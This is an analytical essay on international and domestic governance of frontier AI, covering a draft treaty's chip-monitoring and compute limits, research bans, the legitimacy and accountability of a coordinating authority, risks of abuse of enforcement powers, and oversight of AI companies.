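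Owners would have to move any set of computing hardware more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, about half its maximum at a common level of precision, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and about four years to reach the higher limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. A hidden set of 1,600 chips, worth about $50 million, could reach the higher limit in about two weeks. Enforcing the draft therefore requires finding medium-sized sets of chips as well as huge data centres.

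Intelligence agencies and domestic police would search for existing chips, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access to monitored chips, though tamper-resistant devices could later reduce the number of visits.

Limits on training would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to do more with less computing power. If the computing power needed for a given ability continued to halve every eight months, then two years from now 16 H100s could train a model as capable as today's 10<sup>24</sup>-FLOP model in about six months. Four years from now, they could do it in about three weeks. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that brings superintelligence closer or helps developers evade the checks. They would enforce the ban through the law, interviews and whistleblowers.

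States that refused to take part would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions and travel bans. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join voluntarily once they understand the risk, or in return for security and access to permitted AI. That may be right for countries that can't build frontier AI anyway, but it is much less certain for a country that thinks a secret project could make it a great power.

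Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the draft has no chance of immediate adoption, so they propose reaching it in stages. This would let governments test inspections while the stakes were low. But the early measures wouldn't stop AI from becoming more dangerous, and each delay would make the later measures harder to enforce.

### Which measures depend on accountability at home

The measures in the draft, and the incident channel that already exists on paper, differ in how much they depend on a country's own institutions. The table lists them from easiest to hardest for governments to adopt. Both the order and the assessments are inferences, and the order is not the draft's own timetable.

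| Measure | How well it could work where accountability is weak |
|---|---|
| Warnings about incidents | Well for incidents that other countries could detect, poorly for the rest |
| Declaring and counting chips | Fairly well, if foreign inspectors and intelligence agencies can check the declarations |
| Moving chips to monitored sites | Well for private owners, less well for a secret state project |
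| Limits on training | Fairly well at monitored sites |
| Bans on research | Poorly, because they rely on scientists who can speak freely |

Weak accountability could make some of these measures easier to introduce. Beijing could order Chinese companies to move their chips within weeks. The American government might need a new law, and companies could sue it for compensation or ask a court to block the order. But the draft relies on domestic police to find hidden chips. Police could be very effective against a company that hid chips from the government. In a closed country, though, they would never expose chips that the government itself was hiding, so other countries would have to rely on their own intelligence and on records from chip factories.

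Research bans raise the hardest problem because they rely heavily on whistleblowers, who are least dependable in closed countries. A ruler could also use a ban as an excuse to watch or imprison researchers for other reasons, and outsiders would find it hard to tell this from real enforcement.

A treaty that did not restrict research would be easier to verify in a closed country but would have to lower its computing limits regularly. If the computing power needed for a given model halved every eight months, the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to fall to about 1.25 × 10<sup>23</sup> after two years to keep the same models out of reach. The draft allows governments to change its limits, but each reduction would bring a larger number of ordinary companies and universities under inspection.

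## Who would hold a coordinating authority to account

Someone would have to decide which laboratories to inspect, when to tighten the limits and what to do about a country that refused to comply. Pessimists argue that any authority strong enough to compel a great power would itself be dangerous (premise 6). The danger would depend on what the authority could compel and on who could remove the people running it.

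### Four forms of authority

| Form | What it can compel | Who can remove those in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty among sovereign states | Nothing by itself, though members can retaliate | Each country's own voters or elite |
| Dominant state or bloc | A great deal, through chips, trade and force | Only the voters or elite of the dominant countries |
| International agency with delegated powers | Access and information, as far as members allow | Member governments |
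| World government | Almost anything, if it controls police and armies | Whoever its constitution names, while it obeys the constitution |

In *Global AI governance* (2024), Roberts, Hine and colleagues argue for strengthening the existing mix of treaties, standards bodies and forums, because they think great-power rivalry and badly functioning institutions make a powerful new AI agency unrealistic. Weak institutions have little power to abuse but may also achieve little. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter then worked with the agency to implement it.

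A dominant bloc could do much more. Anthropic argues that elected governments, not authoritarian ones, should be responsible for the rules of advanced AI. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls Amodei's proposed alliance of democracies "Cold War logic in AI clothing". The alliance's leaders would answer to their own voters, but people in China, Indonesia or Nigeria would live under its rules without being able to vote those leaders out.

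Great powers can usually control international agencies more easily than the agencies can control them. In 2002, the United States led a campaign against José Bustani, the head of the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the organisation's members voted to dismiss him. A tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not return to the job. In 2018, China detained Interpol's president, Meng Hongwei, while he was visiting home, and Interpol received his resignation soon afterwards. The head of an AI agency would have similar reasons to fear Washington and Beijing, so the agency might well be too timid to enforce its rules.

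A world government would be dangerous, according to the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, because it would have no rivals and people it harmed could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere. Proposals for AI restraint generally don't call for a world government. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which is among the most demanding, would leave sovereign governments in place.

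### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument for stronger global authority in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

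Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or removed all the glass and metal from the world. Even if only one person in a million had wanted to destroy a city, many cities would have been lost.

His argument runs as follows:

1. If technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This is the hypothesis itself.
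2. Avoiding dangerous research, changing people's motives and restricting materials would each protect against some black balls but not all.
3. General protection therefore requires far stronger preventive policing within countries and far stronger governance between them.

The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. First, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people and governments have varied motives, with many acting largely from self-interest and a few willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

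Bostrom doesn't claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also describes a possible form of extreme policing in which everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would analyse the recordings, and officers would investigate anything suspicious. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output.

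Restraint in frontier AI would not at first require surveillance of citizens. As long as training a dangerous model takes thousands of chips, inspectors can monitor data centres instead. Bostrom treats a race to superintelligence as a case where a few powerful actors have strong incentives to take dangerous risks. More surveillance of citizens does little about that problem, because the missing element is a way to bind governments. He thinks it could even make conflict between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that could tax, conscript and persuade their populations.

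If a few chips became enough to build a dangerous model, the problem would be much more like that of the home-made bomb. An early agreement that stopped such models from being built might therefore need less surveillance than a late one.

The hypothesis also supports a ban on research less than it may seem to. Bostrom's case for preventive policing covers only acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, such as destroying a city. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but that doesn't mean they almost all agree that researchers should go to prison for improving it.

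Bostrom's core argument does not involve accountability. He writes that his hypothesis would in theory be satisfied if one superpower became dominant enough to impose safeguards on everyone else in an emergency. If a single person could cause a global pandemic, he would regard a country that refused mass surveillance to protect privacy as a danger to others, much like a failed state that shelters terrorists. In that situation, a constitution that protects citizens from their government would be the obstacle to safety.

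### The totalitarian threat

The economist Bryan Caplan fears a coordinating authority more than most of the dangers it would be meant to prevent. He wrote a chapter called "The Totalitarian Threat" for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, and posted highlights from a draft on Econlib (2005). The worst totalitarian regimes did not last long. Nazi Germany lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world was just lucky.

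Caplan argues that a totalitarian system survives its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it. While freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn may weaken their belief. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could shut out unwelcome ideas indefinitely. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the great political danger.

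In the finished chapter, which he quotes on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He finds it particularly frightening that "overblown doomsday worries" might "become the rationale for world government". He admits the estimate involves guesswork and says he has never lost a night's sleep over it.

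Caplan's argument depends heavily on his judgment that the risks are "overblown." He wrote in 2008 that of all the catastrophes in the book, including AI, only nuclear war gave him pause. Someone who thinks advanced AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction could accept his account of totalitarianism and still want a stronger authority.

Even then, a weaker authority may be the better choice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a very powerful body would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 4% but create a 5% risk of lasting tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the total risk falls only to 9%. A narrower body that cut the risk of catastrophe to 6% and created a 0.5% risk of tyranny would lower the total to 6.5%. It can therefore be a mistake to choose whichever authority most reduces the risk of catastrophe.

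Others doubt that lasting tyranny is so likely. *Stable totalitarianism*, a guide for people choosing careers, ranks it somewhat below the most urgent global problems because it would take several improbable steps. A regime would first have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. *Singleton*, a forum post, accepts that a single world government would reduce most of the largest risks, except the risk of itself becoming a permanent tyranny.

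A commenter on Caplan's 2005 post argued that a carefully planned world constitution could divide power, and that a would-be despot would lack a foreign enemy to use as an excuse. Another replied that governments already ignore constitutions and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere to go. The reply is more convincing, and a despot can use supposed enemies at home as an excuse, as Stalin did.

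Hanson (2018) criticizes Bostrom in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubting that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warning against relying too heavily on governance. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a forum essay, accuses Bostrom of offering a "one-size-fits-all antidote". A commenter on the essay replied that this is incorrect because Bostrom also discusses the downsides of surveillance and global governance.

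Bostrom acknowledges several dangers. Better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better system. He accepts that building the machinery for "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it. But he notes that surveillance systems and international agreements take years to set up, and that building them calmly may be safer than leaving frightened governments to build them in a crisis.

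### Consent from governments that do not represent their citizens

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane ask what gives an international institution the right to rule, as distinct from whether people believe it has that right. They reject three simple answers.

The consent of states is not enough to make a coordinating authority legitimate, because many governments violate their citizens' rights and have no legitimacy to pass on. Requiring every state's consent would give "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies". The consent of democracies counts for more, but voters have little control over distant officials, and democracies tend to neglect foreigners. Global democracy is not feasible because no worldwide public debates common problems, and no structure exists through which such a public could decide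 them.

Buchanan and Keohane propose what they call the Complex Standard, which has three parts:

- Democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent, for example by reaffirming the treaty at intervals.
- The institution does not persist in violating basic human rights, provides benefits that no feasible alternative would greatly exceed, and broadly does what it claims to do.
- The institution gives outsiders the information they need to judge it, justifies its main decisions in public, and lets people challenge its goals and the terms on which it is accountable.

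An institution that does not fully meet one of the conditions in the second part may still be legitimate if it can correct the fault and the alternative is bad enough.

By this standard, an AI authority would need China's consent to be effective, but that consent would not make it more legitimate, because China's 1.4 billion people cannot remove the government that would speak for them. Excluding China would not give them a say either, and it would leave Chinese developers unrestrained. A council run by the United States and China would also lack the consent of India, Japan and the European democracies.

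Lefkowitz (2016) argues more permissively in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of a free and fair agreement. This might justify a US–Chinese council, at least for a while. But an institution meant to prevent something unprecedented will struggle to prove that it has achieved anything.

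Accountability, as Buchanan and Keohane define it, requires standards, information about whether officials meet them, and someone able to impose a penalty if they don't. It also matters who can impose the penalty. The World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its largest donors. An AI agency that relied on American and Chinese money and chips could easily become accountable mainly to the United States and China.

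Buchanan and Keohane want independent groups to monitor institutions and national legislatures to punish failures. In China, neither could act freely. Foreign journalists and researchers would have to do much of the monitoring, and Chinese citizens would depend on people they had not chosen and might not trust. Keohane later adapted their standard to places that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics, but China is a harder case because its government is strong.

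Secrecy is another difficulty, since inspectors could not publish model weights or military plans. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car. The buyer may not know what is wrong with the car but has good reason not to buy it. An AI agency could avoid much of this suspicion by agreeing in advance which facts it would keep secret and publishing its conclusions about everything else.

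### Which powers a government could abuse at home

A treaty on AI would require governments to watch and punish their own citizens, and some governments would use those powers for other purposes. The risk of misuse differs greatly among these powers. The assessments in the table are inferences from what each power involves.

| Power | What the government would learn or control | Likely abuse |
|---|---|---|
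| Tracking chips | Who owns large sets of AI chips, and where they are | Limited, mainly seizing property from rivals |
| Checking how chips are used | Customers, programs and data | Identifying opponents and stealing trade secrets |
| Inspecting companies | Buildings, documents and staff | Punishing owners who are disloyal |
| Restricting research | What scientists study, publish and discuss | Silencing or imprisoning critics |

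Counter-terrorism law shows how governments can abuse vague international duties. After the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council required all states to make terrorism a serious crime but did not define it. Several governments adopted very broad laws. Ethiopia passed one in 2009 and used it to imprison journalists. A treaty that told governments to punish "dangerous AI research" without defining it would allow the same kind of abuse.

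Governments can also use international enforcement against their critics abroad. China obtained an Interpol notice against Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist living in Germany, which caused him trouble when he travelled until Interpol deleted it in 2018. A government could use a shared list of researchers suspected of breaking an AI treaty in the same way.

A treaty would probably change less in China than these examples suggest, because its government can already search companies and imprison scientists. The harm may be greatest in countries where courts and newspapers still restrain the government but are losing their ability to. There, an international obligation could give leaders a respectable reason to demand powers that judges would otherwise refuse. The United States, where constraints on the executive weakened sharply in 2025, also faces this danger.

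Research bans can also be hard for citizens to judge, because explaining a ban can reveal the knowledge it is meant to suppress. In Bostrom's example of the easily made bomb, a government that banned nuclear physics could not say why, and citizens would have to accept closed university departments and dismissed scientists on trust. He notes that in the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* decided to publish secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the government. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, believed that secrecy helped the nuclear establishment avoid scrutiny. A ban on certain AI training methods could raise the same conflict, since a precise description of a forbidden method would also tell people how to use it.

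Most people affected by such a ban would be harmless. *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, published in The Daily Economy, describes a scenario in which 999 of every 1,000 people doing risky work have good intentions. Even under a fair licensing system, nearly all the monitoring would fall on people who had done nothing wrong.

### Safeguards that leave enforcement intact

The simplest protection is a narrow mandate. For biotechnology, Bostrom suggests starting with measures such as tracking key equipment, screening people who work in certain laboratories and improving whistleblower systems. He warns that these would cover only some dangers and perhaps only for a time. The equivalent for AI is to track large sets of specialised chips and leave laptops, phones and private conversations alone. This limit barely weakens enforcement while dangerous training still needs thousands of chips,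 but the mandate would come under pressure to widen as that number fell.

Splitting control of a database among several parties can prevent most abuse while allowing most legitimate searches. Bostrom describes a system in which several independent parties must agree before anyone can use the information, and each official sees only what is needed. Suppose five organisations hold keys to a database of chip users, and any three can approve a search. If each independently approves 10% of abusive requests and 90% of proper ones, fewer than 1% of abusive searches and about 99% of proper ones go ahead. Requiring all five to agree would block almost all abuse but also about 41% of proper searches. The protection disappears if one government controls three of the five, so some keyholders would have to be foreign.

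Expiry dates are less dependable. The American law behind the bulk collection of phone records had one, and Congress extended the law in 2010 and 2011, while the public didn't know how the government was using it. Congress ended bulk collection when the law next came up for renewal in 2015, after Edward Snowden had revealed the programme. The expiry date forced a vote, but the result changed only because the facts had been published. In a country where the legislature obeys the government, renewal would be a formality.

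A fixed end date for the whole agreement could encourage cheating, so it would be safer to let only particular powers lapse, especially those over people. The authority to question scientists or block publications could end after two years unless the parties renewed it, while inspectors continued to count chips.

Published findings would help most where officials can't control the publisher. Each government could report how many searches and arrests it made under the treaty, and the agency could publish its own count beside the government's. People on a list of suspects would also need somewhere to appeal. The Security Council's blacklist of suspected terrorists had no independent reviewer until 2010, when the first ombudsperson took office. The Council had created the post in December 2009, after a European court ruled against the way the list worked. Such an appeal can come after a search,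 so it need not give anyone time to hide chips.

A determined dictator could still imprison a scientist on another pretext. But these safeguards could keep the treaty from supplying the evidence, and other members could refuse to share information with a government that misused it.

### The same question for AI companies

Without a public authority, companies decide how fast frontier AI develops. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei acknowledging that, after authoritarian governments, "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", because they control data centres and frontier models and can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

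Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a few executives and officials are making the important decisions in private. Sam Altman said the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it, and Austin writes that nobody elected him to make that choice. Austin also cites a poll in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction while safeguards were put in place.

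Even a company's own directors may be unable to restrain its chief executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days.

The White House Accord does little to change this. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, notes that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. Buchanan and Keohane say accountability requires standards, information and penalties. The accord therefore falls short, because it offers some standards, gives information mostly to insiders, and provides no penalty.

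Amodei's plan goes further by having outside evaluators work inside each company. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He expects poorly paid evaluators to end up applying for jobs at the companies they are supposed to check, and well-paid ones to depend on the same investors as those companies. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

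Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but notes that each of his proposals would also benefit Anthropic. That is a reason for caution but doesn't make the proposals wrong. Amodei also calls on governments to require the same access at other companies, and he argues that a slower pace would give the public more time to deliberate. Government backing doesn't guarantee effective oversight, since official supervisors worked inside large American banks before the 2008 financial crisis.

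Agreements between companies to slow down raise a further suspicion that rivals may be jointly limiting what they produce to protect their profits. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law a ruse. Earlier experience with industry-led bodies is also discouraging. Roberts and colleagues recall that in 2020 the campaign group Access Now left the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies had helped to found, after concluding that the partnership had failed to change its corporate members' attitudes.

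Unaccountable companies are an easier problem than an unaccountable world authority, because governments can regulate companies. Without needing China's agreement, Congress could give evaluators a legal right of entry, require the evaluators to report to a public regulator, and let that regulator impose fines.
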